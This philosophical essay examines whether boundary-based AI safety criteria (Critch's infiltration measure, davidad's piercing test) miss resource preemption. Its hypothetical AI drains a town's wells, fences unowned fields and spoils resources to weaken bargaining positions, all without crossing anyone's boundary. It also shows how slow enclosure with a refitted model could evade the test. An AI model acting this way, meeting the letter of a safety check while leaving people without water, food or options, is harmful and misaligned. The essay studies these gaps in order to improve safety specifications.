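# Resource preemption and the Lockean proviso for AI that never touches anyone

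## What a boundary criterion says, and what it leaves outside

Resource preemption means taking, using up or controlling resources that other people would have used, without touching their bodies, minds or belongings. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of building data centres in a dry, one-town valley. Nobody owns the hills around the town, and local law gives groundwater to whoever pumps it. The AI fences the hills where the townspeople graze their goats, sinks wells deeper than theirs, and signs a twenty-year contract for nearly all the power that the valley's only power station can produce. It does this without injuring, deceiving or stealing from anyone. Three years later the town's wells are dry, the herds are gone, and the residents can either buy water by the truckload or leave.

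Most people would probably agree that the AI has done something to the town, but it is harder to say which rule it broke. Some proposals for safe AI rely on a boundary criterion, a rule that counts an AI's act as permissible, or at least as non-coercive, if it crosses no one's boundary. A boundary, or membrane, is whatever separates an agent's inside from its surroundings, such as skin, a mind's filters or a firewall. The AI in the valley crossed no boundary, so it meets the criterion. This may be a defect in the criterion, or the problem may belong to some other rule. Deciding which requires knowing exactly what a boundary criterion measures, which its advocates have described in some detail.

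### Why boundaries and not preferences

It is hard to make an AI treat people well by having it give them what they want, because wants are difficult to observe, they conflict, and a capable AI can change them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed starting from boundaries instead in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the opening post of a series. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, the separation between two social groups that avoid each other, and a national border. A boundary in his sense must actually separate a living system from its surroundings, in a way that does not depend entirely on that system's own opinion, so not just any rule or custom that somebody favours counts.

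Critch aims to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences", a phrase that *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* quotes with approval. His main reason is that outsiders can check them. An observer can only infer a preference from behaviour, but can detect a boundary statistically, by measuring how much the state of one side reveals about the state of the other. The same post gives the example of a bacterium, which an AI would respect by leaving its membrane intact, without needing a theory of what bacteria want. In what he labels speculation, Critch also suggests that very different kinds of creature would tend to settle on respect for boundaries as a norm, because they could all recognise a boundary.

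Critch also argues from bargaining. Theories of bargaining usually need a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. That point is stable only if something protects it from the other party during the talks. *«Boundaries», Part 1* points out that for many people the protected fallback is their home, where they can go and mind their own business if they break off the talks.

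David Dalrymple, who writes under the name davidad, has a more practical interest. He wants an AI that can get humanity through the period of greatest danger before anyone has solved the problem of specifying human values. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), stated the hope as the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). Imagine a model of the world that predicts how events will unfold over some finite period. The hypothesis is that there exists a set of features of such predicted histories with these properties:

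- People can understand the features.
- Each feature has a score of zero at best and a negative score otherwise.
- If all the scores stay near zero, humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe.
- Keeping the scores there is feasible with technology within the reach of science.

The set would demand more than a ban on killing everyone, but much less than everything humanity would endorse on full reflection. In davidad's analogy, one can protect a listener's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

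Here davidad conjectured that such a set exists, but he did not claim to have the finished list. His optimism rested largely on work by Critch and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, on formalising boundaries. In March 2024 he added a note saying that the draft was largely outdated by his later plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA. The idea that prohibiting boundary crossings could achieve much of AI safety still requires a definition of what counts as a crossing.

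### Critch's definition

Critch's formal version, which came later in the same series, starts from the whole world. Write Wₜ for its complete state at time t. Time moves in steps, and the next state depends on the present one, with some randomness, and on nothing earlier. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain. Critch then divides everything in Wₜ into four parts, leaving nothing out and counting nothing twice:

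- Vₜ, the viscera, is the inside of the living system. For a person this covers organs, memories and thoughts.
- Aₜ, the active boundary, consists of those features of the boundary that the inside mainly controls. Critch interprets these as the system's actions.
- Pₜ, the passive boundary, consists of those features that the surroundings mainly control. Critch interprets these as perceptions. On a natural reading they include whatever reaches a body by its ordinary routes, such as light on the retina or water in the mouth.
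- Eₜ, the environment, is everything else.

Influence is supposed to run outward through the actions, A, and inward through the perceptions, P. If the boundary were perfect, then from one moment to the next the environment would not directly affect the viscera or the actions, and the viscera would not directly affect the environment or the perceptions. Statisticians call a set of variables a Markov blanket when, once you know those variables, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because real boundaries leak, and directed because it has one channel out and another in.

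The size of the inward leak is what Critch calls infiltration:

> Infil(φ) = Agg over all t ≥ 0 of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, and Agg is any reasonable way of combining the values for all moments into one number, such as an average or a maximum. The conditional mutual information I(X ; Y | Z) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. It equals H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Y gives no information about X beyond what Z gives.

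Infiltration is how much better an observer could predict a person's next inner state and next action by learning the state of the surroundings, if the observer already knew everything about the person's current inner state, actions and perceptions.

Suppose a machine in the next room tosses a fair coin and, on heads, sends a burst of radiation through the wall that damages a sleeping man's liver. Nothing registers on his skin or senses. An observer who knows only V, A and P has one bit of uncertainty about whether the liver will be damaged, and learning the coin's result removes it, so that step contributes one bit of infiltration. Now suppose instead that someone shows the man the coin when he is awake, and he remembers the result. The toss affects his inner state just as surely as before, but P already contains the result, so learning about the coin itself adds nothing and the contribution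 is zero.

Exfiltration is the mirror image:

> Exfil(φ) = Agg over all t ≥ 0 of I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

This is how much a person's inner state reveals about what happens next outside the person, beyond what their actions and the outside world already show. A device that read thoughts directly from the brain and acted on them would raise it. It roughly measures lost privacy, and it matters less for the valley.

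Critch connects infiltration with autonomy through a decision rule, r, which takes the current viscera, actions and perceptions, but not the environment, and returns probabilities for the next viscera and actions. If r describes the system perfectly, infiltration must be zero, because the environment adds no information about the system's next step beyond what those inputs provide. Critch's full definition of a living system is a part of the world whose boundary and viscera together carry out a decision process that keeps the whole arrangement going, including the boundary.

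The decision rule also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. If two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, each following its own decision rule, and both rules keep working, neither has violated the other's boundary. Something similar presumably holds for a patient who agrees to surgery. However, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad treats surgery as a case that needs additional "boundary protocols", and says he does not yet see how to fill in their mathematics.

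The definition also has technical weaknesses. Infiltration depends on φ, so two analysts with different ideas about what might happen to a person can compute different values for the same body. The formalism also uses a single clock for the whole world, which davidad calls "clearly inadequate" in the same exchange. He would prefer an ordering in which some events come causally before others and the rest have no fixed order. These problems make infiltration harder to compute, but they have little to do with the town's complaint about its lost water.

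### Piercing as prediction error

Critch's formula gives a running total of leakage, but to judge an AI's conduct we also need to know which act caused the leakage. In a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad defined piercing, in plain terms, as affecting an agent's inside by a route other than its ordinary perception and action.

His definition compares two simplified models of the agent, both checked against a detailed physical model of the world. One is the abstract model that represents the boundary, in which influence can travel only by the permitted routes. The other is the best model that uses the same division into parts but allows any causal connection across the boundary. L₀ is the prediction error of the restricted model, and L₁ is that of the unrestricted one. The gap L₀ − L₁ is the prediction error added by assuming that the boundary holds.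 An act pierces the boundary if it makes this gap larger than it would have been without the act.

The two definitions are closely related. Suppose that error is measured by the average logarithmic score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts, and that each model is the best of its kind. Then the restricted model's error in predicting the agent's next inner state and action is H(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ). The unrestricted model's error is the same expression conditioned on Eₜ as well. The restricted model's error minus the unrestricted model's error is the term inside Critch's infiltration formula. Unlike Critch's definition, davidad's includes a counterfactual, so the AI is responsible only for leakage that would not have occurred without its act.

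He also stresses that these boundaries divide up a causal model, not physical space, so physical contact is not the test. Ordinary speech reaches a person by a route that the abstract model already includes, while a sound loud enough to damage the ear does something that the model's account of hearing leaves out. This improves on a rule against touching, but it also means that an effect can be very large without piercing a boundary, provided it arrives by a route the model includes.

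### What the environment still offers

Four older terms describe what happened in the valley better than the vocabulary of membranes. A commons is a resource open to everyone in some group, as the pasture and the groundwater were before the AI arrived. Appropriation is making an unowned thing one's property, with a right to exclude others. Enclosure is closing off something that was open to all, so that others can no longer enter or use it; a fence can do this with or without legal title. The Lockean proviso, named after the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, is a condition on appropriation: whoever takes an unowned thing must leave enough, and as good, for others, or must leave them no worse off.

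*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests that it may be possible to formalise and enforce the boundaries of physical property as well. This wider criterion would protect the townspeople's goats and houses, but not the hills or the groundwater, because nobody owned them. It could also leave the town worse off, because Critch lists fences as boundaries. If the company's fence counts the same as a family's, the herder who climbs over it to reach the old pasture is now the one who crosses a boundary.

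The bargaining argument runs into a similar difficulty. Suppose the town and the AI negotiate over how to use the valley, and a deal is worth 100 to the two of them together. If the talks fail, the town gets 40 and the AI gets 20. Splitting the remaining 40 equally gives the town 60. John Nash's bargaining solution gives this equal split of the gains when the parties can transfer value freely. Now suppose the AI drains the wells before the talks begin, so that the town's fallback drops to 10 while its own stays at 20. The gains from a deal rise to 70, and an equal split leaves the town with 45. The AI has shifted 15 units from the town to itself without entering anyone's home, and although the residents can still refuse a deal and go home, doing so now leaves them with less.

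Advocates of boundaries mostly know this. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* describes its subject as "bare minimum safety" and does not promise good outcomes outside the membrane. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) imagines an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. People die, even though the AI has technically respected their boundaries throughout. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agreed that boundaries will not cover all of safety, and that goods such as clean water and clean air will probably need their own specification.

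davidad's earliest version already had a separate term for access to resources. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023; MVP stands for "minimum viable product") reproduces his August 2022 sketch of a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that would guarantee every citizen a baseline of security and do nothing more. Its score is the minimum, over all citizens, of two things: how far anyone has violated their boundaries, and how far they fall short of "baseline access to natural resources". The second is a floor, a minimum of resources or options that others must leave or supply to each person. He returned to the idea in a comment on his 2022 plan, where his example of a baseline was enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. So the pure boundary criterion is narrower than what davidad, its best-known advocate, wants.

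The floor has to be a separate term because the boundary measure can stay at zero when resources run out. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, describes a bacterium whose membrane keeps toxins out and energy in. That membrane can be intact while the water around the bacterium contains no food. In Critch's formula, the environment Eₜ appears only as a possible source of leaks, and the formula measures those leaks conditional on perception, P. The valley's groundwater level is part of E, but it reaches the residents through their tap water, which they see and drink and which therefore belongs to P. For an observer who already knows P, the groundwater level adds nothing to the prediction of what the residents' bodies will do next, so the leak term is zero whether the wells are full or dry.

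Critch's wider account of survival requires a "sufficiently hospitable" environment, so a town that died of thirst would fail that condition. But the condition is not part of the infiltration formula, and it covers only whether the system can carry on. The residents of the valley can carry on, but they have a smaller option set, meaning the outcomes they can bring about by their own choices, such as keeping goats, watering a field or turning down the company's offer. Residents can lose many of these options as the aquifer drains, down to the point of bare survival, while infiltration stays at zero.

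## Taking food, land and energy without crossing a boundary

In a simple example, a villager can each day either stay at home or gather food in one of four unowned fields outside the village. With all four fields open, she can bring about five outcomes. An AI then fences the fields one after another and plants them with a fuel crop.

| Fields still open | Outcomes the villager can bring about | Infiltration |
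|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 (staying at home) | 0 |

Infiltration, Critch's leak measure, stays at zero, as it did when the valley's wells ran dry, because the change reaches her only through her perceptions. She can see from her door which gates are shut, and if a hedge hides one, that gate cannot change her plans until she walks up to it.

Counting outcomes is crude because it counts a bog and a wheat field equally. There are finer measures, some of them expressed in bits. But any sensible measure of what she can do will fall as the gates close, while infiltration will not change.

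### Preemption and its neighbours

Preemption covers only what other people would otherwise have used, so the AI would preempt nothing by fencing a cliff ledge that no villager could ever reach.

Taking a sack of grain from the villager's kitchen would be theft because she owns the grain, but she doesn't own the fields, so fencing them isn't theft. How much taking counts as theft therefore depends on how much a community has already divided into property. An AI could strip two identical hillsides and commit theft on only one, because someone had registered a title to it.

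Failing to help is also different from fencing a field. Suppose the AI could drain a marsh and give the village a fifth field, but doesn't. The villager still has the five outcomes she would have had if the AI had never existed, whereas fencing a field leaves her with fewer. If the AI takes all the fields and later declines to share the harvest, that can look like a failure to help, but the AI created her need by taking the fields.

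Fencing off every field is closer to imprisoning the villager than it looks. She has the same single outcome left whether the AI fences all four fields or bricks up her door and leaves the fields open. The difference is that the AI blocks her destinations in the first case and her movement in the second. In a more realistic model, the fenced-out villager could still walk the lanes and visit a neighbour, which a prisoner could not do. She may, however, go without the food that jailers usually give their prisoners.

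Ordinary competition can also preempt resources without crossing a boundary. A man who gets up early and picks the best field clean takes food his neighbour would have used, but he gets tired and can work only one field, so she still has three others. An AI that runs day and night can do the same thing to all four and leave her nothing. It need not fence anything off, as a commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* implies with the example of an AI whose activity, as a distant consequence, makes food unaffordable. Tolerable competition and harmful preemption therefore differ in degree, and since neither involves a boundary crossing, somebody has to decide on other grounds where the line falls.

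### The question about food

*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asks its readers for examples of harm that involve no piercing. A commenter responded with seven test cases, and davidad answered each of them. Three bear on resources:

- Destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body: "Almost surely not" a piercing.
- Having a cure for a dying person and not sharing it: "Definitely not".
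- Enclosing an occupied house completely in concrete: "Probably".

He reasons that omitting a beneficial act, such as providing the cure, has no counterfactual impact, because the dying person would have had no cure without the AI either.

In the concrete example, he appeals to what people can normally do. An abstract model of human beings predicts that they can get from one nearby street to another in a few simple steps. Concrete around the house makes that prediction fail, and he uses "piercing" to mean added prediction error. If someone is already effectively a prisoner, he says, pouring more concrete adds no further error, so it would not count as piercing.

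Davidad gives no separate argument that taking people's food crosses no boundary, but one follows fairly naturally from his definition. A model of human beings already covers how people search, go hungry and weaken when they find nothing to eat, and nothing gets inside them by a route that the model leaves out. He draws the practical conclusion that an agenda for AI safety will also have to specify "a handful of constructive goals", and his examples are clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere.

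Another commenter asked whether davidad was sure of his answer about the cure even when the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. The question has force because *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as expecting that his plan could stop people dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the Markov blanket and treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary. An AI that is supposed to prevent pandemics would fail at its job if it withheld a cure from someone with an infection, even though it would not have pierced any boundary itself.

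Hunger neither grows inside the body like a tumour nor invades it like a virus, so it fits neither side of that division. An AI could protect everyone in the village from every intruder and still have no reason to reopen a field.

A constructive goal would oblige the AI to help people, at least up to a point. Prohibitions rule out acts, whereas this kind of goal describes a condition the AI must maintain whatever threatens it, including a drought the AI did not cause. Such a goal can also take the form described in davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis. For example, the score might be zero when everyone has at least 2,000 kilocalories of food and three litres of drinkable water a day, and negative when anyone has less. People can understand this standard, and meeting it requires no new science.

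But suppose the AI fences all four fields and leaves a food parcel on the villager's doorstep every morning. It gets a perfect score of zero on both sustenance and infiltration, yet she has only one outcome left. In answer to another of the seven cases, davidad says that giving people food is probably no violation as long as they keep the typical amount of control over whether to accept it. She keeps that control in the sense that she can refuse the parcel, but she would starve if she did. A right to refuse food is worth much more to someone who can get it elsewhere. She also now depends on the AI to keep delivering food.

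### Why location and not food?

The concrete counts because people typically control where they go. They also typically control whether they eat, so it is fair to ask why that control doesn't count too.

One can run davidad's test on both. Suppose the abstract model predicts that a person who sets out for the next street gets there 99 times in 100, and that a person who sets out to get food succeeds just as often. Under the logarithmic score, a model that gave probability p to what actually happened has an error of −log₂ p bits. While the abstract model is accurate, its average error is about 0.08 bits per attempt. Once the concrete is in place, every attempt to reach the street fails, and the model's error on each is −log₂ 0.01, or 6.64 bits. A model that took account of the concrete would make no error. The test measures the gap between the two models' errors, which therefore rises from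 at most 0.08 bits to 6.64.

If the AI fences the fields instead, every attempt to get food fails, and the arithmetic is the same. The point about extra concrete also applies, because a second fence around a field that nobody can enter adds nothing to the error.

So the different verdicts come from a choice about which regularities to include in the abstract model. Critch's formula gives location no special status either. A man who opens his front door, sees a grey wall and stays in has perceived the concrete, so infiltration is zero, as it was for the villager and her gates. The concrete produces an error only if the model also has to predict where people are. If it does, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also have to predict whether they eat.

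There are some decent replies on davidad's side. A person walks with her own body, and the link between moving her legs and being somewhere else is close to what makes the movement an action at all, while whether she finds food depends on rain, locusts and other hungry people. Access to food has also varied widely through history, so a good model of typical human life should allow for failure. If the model gave an attempt to get food a 70% chance of success, each failure would produce an error of 1.74 bits instead of 6.64. That makes the piercing smaller, but the average error while the model was accurate would have been 0.88 bits, so the gap still grows by at least 0.86 bits.

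A better reply is that freedom of movement can be shared. Two people can usually both walk wherever they like without getting in each other's way, but they cannot both eat the same loaf. If control over food were part of everybody's boundary, people would cross each other's boundaries whenever they bought food, whereas a ban on walling people in can protect everyone at once. This is probably the real reason for leaving food out, although it concerns what makes a rule workable and has nothing to do with prediction error.

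Someone who wants taking food to count as piercing a boundary can also appeal to davidad's own idea of "operating conditions". He says that a sound can pierce a boundary if it goes beyond the range in which the boundary normally works, and that a gift of food is harmless while it stays within that range. Three weeks without a meal is surely outside it too. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on the use of Markov blankets in the life sciences, argues that living systems continually destroy and regenerate their own boundaries. If so, a body needs a steady supply of material to maintain its boundary, and cutting off the supply slowly dissolves it. This is a good argument for counting starvation as piercing, but it doesn't cover the villager, because her daily parcel is enough for her skin to keep renewing itself.

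The definition also does not include a date at which control counts as "typical". If engineers refit the abstract model thirty years after the fences went up, it will describe people who have never set foot in those fields, and the fences will cause no error. The same would be true of a city in which everyone had grown up behind concrete. The remark that more concrete adds nothing is harmless when it concerns one person who is already shut in. But an AI that closed things off slowly enough, with its model refitted along the way, could shut in everybody and never register a piercing. Whoever uses the test therefore has to choose a date for the comparison.

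### Drawing the membrane wider

In the thread under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, one reply says that whether destroying someone's food sources pierces their membrane depends on how far the membrane extends. If it included property rights, the destruction could count as piercing. The commenter who raised the question points out that this protects the wrong person, since "my food sources are not my property, they're a farmer's property". Someone further down the thread suggests extending parts of a person's membrane beyond property to whatever affects her survival.

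The mathematics does not forbid drawing a person's boundary to include resources outside the body. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that the boundary of a mind is nested and sometimes includes items in the environment, so the skin has no special status in the formalism. However, that work is about minds, and resources such as a wheat field are not obviously part of anyone's mind.

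The main objection to widening the membrane comes from a commenter who suspects that, for any definition, it will be fairly easy to find simple ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing the membrane, or to show that the definition becomes unworkable once other people have similar membranes, or both. His deliberately absurd example is a person whose membrane is her "entire state", which he later explained meant one of the fifty United States. She would be very safe, because nobody could touch her without crossing a state line. But millions of other people would have to pierce her membrane all the time. To get anything done, they would need some notion of implied consent, and then, he argues, "the 'membrane' isn't doing any work".

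Another participant correctly replied that the commenter hadn't proved his claim about all possible membranes. But the commenter doesn't need that claim to challenge the villager's case. If her membrane includes the four fields, her neighbour's must include them too, and each pierces the other's membrane by picking a bean. The village needs a rule about shares or permission to settle who may pick what, and with that rule it can decide every case without mentioning membranes.

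The best solution is probably for the membrane to include her typical ability to get enough food from somewhere, but not a claim on any particular field. The neighbour who gets up early then doesn't pierce it, because the other fields will feed her, but the AI does when it closes the last field she needs. Such claims are compatible as long as there is enough food for everyone, which answers most of the objection about overlap.

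The drawback of this version is that, to apply it, an AI has to know how much food is left, how much people need and who else is taking it. Critch preferred boundaries to preferences mainly because outsiders can detect boundaries statistically, and no such measurement will find the edge of "enough food from somewhere". The person in the thread who proposed extending membranes to property more or less accepts this, and says he doesn't want to regard piercing as necessarily objective. The resulting requirement also looks a lot like the Lockean proviso. davidad asks for much the same protection against hunger, but he lists it as a separate goal. Separating the two seems better, because "piercing" then keeps a fairly definite meaning and people can argue openly about how much is enough.

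### A home to go back to

The villager can still bargain if she has something the AI wants, such as her labour or her knowledge of the soil. Critch argues that boundaries help people in her position by protecting their fallback. Negotiators call this fallback a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), and Sebenius's *BATNAs in negotiation* connects it with the disagreement point in game theory.

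Simple bargaining models treat the fallback, what each side gets if talks fail, as a constant. *«Boundaries», Part 1* notes that Nash wrote about the weakness of this assumption in 1953, since what people do during the talks can change the fallback. In Critch's example, someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, and the other side has him arrested when he could otherwise have gone home. Critch suggests that a strong physical boundary around each party might keep the fallback fixed. Failing that, a social convention might protect a boundary. Failing that too, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which party they would be. With a strong boundary in place, either side can break off talks and use the resources inside its own membrane.

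How well that fallback works depends on what is inside. A household with a well, a full cellar and solar panels can hold out for a long time, but the villager has a house with a bed in it and has always got her food from outside.

Suppose that she and the AI have 100 units to divide if they agree, and that each gets their fallback plus half of what is left, as the town and the AI did in the valley.

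| Situation | AI's fallback | Her fallback | Surplus | She gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can use the fields | 0 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Nobody can use the fields | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The AI alone farms the fields | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

Nobody enters her house in any of these situations. If her fallback is h and the AI's is a, her share is h + (100 − h − a)/2, or 50 + (h − a)/2. Her share falls by half a unit for every unit the AI removes from her fallback or adds to its own. If her fallback is zero and the AI's reaches 100, her share is zero, because the AI no longer needs her.

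The middle row is perhaps the nastiest. The AI gains 20 units by spoiling the fields, even though it gets no crop from them and its own fallback stays at zero. An AI that bargains this way can have a reason to destroy things it can't use, even if it observes a boundary criterion perfectly.

These numbers hold only if the two sides can transfer value like money and each unit is worth as much as the last. In the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 1*, John Wentworth defends a similar assumption for another bargaining rule, provided the sums are small enough, and Daniel Kokotajlo replies that they won't be in the games that matter most. The first loaf of bread, for example, matters far more to a hungry person than the fiftieth. Without the assumption, the villager does worse, because she needs a deal more urgently than the AI does. Nash's solution picks the division that maximises the product of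 the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the value of x units to her grows only as the square root of x, while the AI values every unit equally, she gets about 68, 33 and 13 units in the three situations instead of 70, 50 and 20.

None of this refutes Critch, who explained how a fallback can stay fixed during negotiations but did not promise that it would be worth having. The AI in the table does its damage before negotiations start. One could remove this advantage by setting each side's fallback at what it was before the AI took anything, which is roughly how the philosopher David Gauthier used his version of the Lockean proviso. Critch's veil of ignorance might lead to the same result. People who did not know whether they would be the villager or the AI's owner would want the house protected, but they would surely ask about the fields too. An agreement that covered the fields would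 protect something outside anyone's membrane.

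## Whether exclusion from resources is coercion

Suppose the AI has fenced all four of the villager's fields. It stops leaving parcels on her doorstep and instead offers her a day's food for every day she works in its fuel plant. She accepts because she would otherwise starve. Many people would call this coercion, but under a boundary criterion it is not, because the AI has never crossed her boundary. Philosophers and economists have long argued about cases like hers, usually with a landlord or a mine owner in the AI's place.

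### Threats and offers

Robert Nozick's "Coercion" (1969) gives the best-known analysis of coercion. Roughly, one person coerces another by threatening to make a choice worse for him, so that he avoids it because of the threat. An offer makes a choice better, and Nozick thought that offers do not normally coerce. Whether a proposal makes things better or worse depends on the baseline we compare it with. Nozick used the normal or expected course of events, and he pointed out that "expected" can mean what people would predict or what morality requires.

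He illustrated the difference with a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain job. The proposal is an offer compared with the predicted beating, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave, which is to beat no one. Nozick suggested that when the predicted and the morally required course of events differ, we should use the one the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

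The AI's proposal to employ the villager is an offer if we compare it with the hunger she can now expect without the job. It is a threat if the AI ought to have left the fields open, because refusing would then leave her without food she should have been able to gather. So we have to decide whether the AI was entitled to the fields before we can say whether it coerces her. Nozick's account also covers only proposals, so an AI that fences the fields and never speaks to the villager does not coerce her on this account, however hungry she gets.

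### The owner of the only spring

The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted a definition of coercion that did not depend on rights, because he thought rights exist partly to prevent coercion and so cannot be used to define it. *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) defines coercion as arranging a person's alternatives so that he serves the coercer's purposes and not his own. Getting in someone's way is not enough. Someone who borrows the library book I wanted does not coerce me, and neither does a famous painter who charges a very high fee for a portrait, since I can live without one.

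Hayek treats water differently. He imagines people who settle at an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. Then a second spring dries up, and they must do whatever the owner of the remaining spring demands. He calls this "a clear case of coercion". The villager is in a similar position when the AI controls all the food and sets the terms on which she may eat.

Outside such monopolies, Hayek looks at the purpose of the harmful act. If it was not meant to make me serve someone else's ends, it affects my freedom no differently from a fire or a flood. Oddly, this means that in the earlier bargaining example, the AI coerced the villager when it spoiled the fields just to weaken her position, but not when it fenced them because it wanted the crop, even though the fencing left her with even less. After fencing the fields, the AI would coerce her only if it later used its control of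 her food to dictate terms.

An AI that has no use for human labour never reaches that later stage. It could take every field in the district without coercing anyone in Hayek's sense, because it wants nothing from them. Critics who want to show that a boundary criterion misclassifies preemption as non-coercive therefore get little help from Hayek's definition in the case that should probably worry them most.

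Hayek's remedies help them more. One is to make a monopolist of something essential treat all customers alike. That would stop an AI from singling out a particular herder, though it could still charge the whole valley the same ruinous price for water. The other is to keep property dispersed. Hayek thinks a person can be free while owning almost nothing, as long as no single agent exclusively controls everything he needs to carry out his plans. The AI in the valley violates this condition whatever its motives are.

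The historian Ronald Hamowy thought Hayek's definition of coercion was far too broad. In his example, from *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, a guest cares enormously about his social standing, and a host will invite him only if he washes all the silver and china after the party. The invitation is vital to something the guest values highly, so by Hayek's standard the host coerces him. Hayek later added the condition that the coercer's action must leave the other person worse off, in that person's own view, than he would have been without it. This again requires a baseline. If the second spring dried up by itself, it is no longer obvious that the owner of the first has made anyone worse off. The AI in the valley has a weaker defence, because it dried up the town's wells itself.

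### If only violations of rights count

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard replied to Hayek in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, available online as Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*. He restricts coercion to physical violence, or the threat of it, against someone's person or "(just) property". In his view, the owner of the spring in Hayek's example supplies a vital service and may refuse to sell, since he did not poison the other springs and is not responsible for the desert. Rothbard compares him to the only doctor in a town during an epidemic. If the doctor coerces patients by refusing to treat them, they may presumably use force to make him work, which Rothbard calls enslavement. He sees no middle position between treating a refusal to trade as aggression, which others may meet with force, and treating anyone who uses force against it as the aggressor.

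The doctor is a good example for labour, but a weaker one for natural resources. His skill is part of him, whereas the spring would flow without its owner. One can consistently hold that nobody may conscript the doctor and that the thirsty may drink from the spring. Rothbard also relies on the owner not having dried up the other springs. The AI did dry up the wells, so his defence would have to be that the townspeople never owned the groundwater. Whether the AI coerced them would then depend almost entirely on what counts as "just" in his definition.

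His reply rests on a more general libertarian claim, that only violating someone's rights reduces their freedom. Nozick adopted a version of it in his later book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he argued that when other people's actions leave me with few options, whether I act voluntarily depends on whether they had a right to act as they did. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a justly imprisoned murderer would then not be in prison against his will. He plainly is, even though most people think we are justified in keeping him there.

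In *The Problem of Property*, Widerquist accuses libertarians of arguing in a circle because they defend strong property rights as a way to protect freedom, then define freedom as having those rights respected. In his view, anyone who bases a theory on freedom must derive property rights from freedom. A libertarian can escape the circle by basing property on something else, such as the work people put into things. That position is consistent, but under it, saying that the fence takes no freedom from the villager only restates that the AI owns the field, so it can't also be a reason to believe that the AI owns it.

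Widerquist is also replying to the libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson, who distinguishes interference from prevention. As Widerquist reports the view, I interfere with you if I stop something you have already started, or perhaps already intended to do. If I stop you before that, I merely prevent you. On this view, the first person to claim a piece of land interferes with nobody, even if latecomers starve for lack of it.

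Widerquist denies that the distinction between interfering with someone and merely preventing him from doing something has any ethical weight. He imagines being born in a vacant lot while someone builds high walls around it. Because a newborn has no plans to leave, the builder and the guards who later stand on the walls would only be preventing him from leaving, not interfering with him. The same reasoning applies to property owners. Governments were collecting taxes long before any living owner was born, so taxation would not interfere with owners but only prevent them from ever having untaxed property.

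In the valley, Narveson's distinction would protect the herders, who were grazing their goats on the hills before the AI came. Widerquist makes a similar point about history, since many peoples used their land as a commons long before anyone privatised it. But under Narveson's distinction, the herders' children, born after the fence went up, would have no complaint. davidad's test for piercing has the same weakness if engineers refit its model after the fences go up.

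### Fences and furnaces

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that an owner can bargain by withholding food because the law forbids everyone else to take it. Part of what the owner sells is release from that prohibition. A person with no food and no land must therefore find someone to pay her, on terms the payer accepts, or the law will keep her hungry. Hale thought that workers also coerce, by withholding their labour, and that calling something coercion does not condemn it.

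Cohen makes a related argument in "Freedom and Money" that people without money lack freedom from other people's interference. Many political philosophers had said that a poor person is free to do things but lacks the means. In Cohen's example, a woman too poor to buy a ticket is able to walk onto a train with an empty seat, but somebody stops her or puts her off.

These arguments apply to the villager's fields. Suppose she climbs the fence with a ladder. The AI can let her pick beans, build the fence higher, or have a robot drag her out. Dragging her out would probably cross her boundary. The fence had only postponed the contact, and an AI that followed a boundary criterion covering only bodies and minds would have to let her eat. Calling the police would not avoid this either, at least on davidad's counterfactual definition, because the officer would not have touched her without the call.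 A criterion that counted only what the AI did with its own machinery would not count the officer's contact.

Someone can enclose a resource without ever touching the people they exclude, for example by building a wall too high to climb, which needs no guard. Using a resource up never requires touching anyone.

Suppose the AI burns all of an unowned wood near the village in a single winter to run its machines, but never fences it off. In spring the villager walks in with her axe and finds ash. Nobody would stop her from cutting down a tree if any were left. Hale's argument does not apply, because no law keeps her from the wood, and neither does Cohen's, because there is no conductor to stop her. The same is true if the AI's panels absorb a third of the sunlight before it reaches her beans, and her crop fails even though she is free to go anywhere and touch anything.

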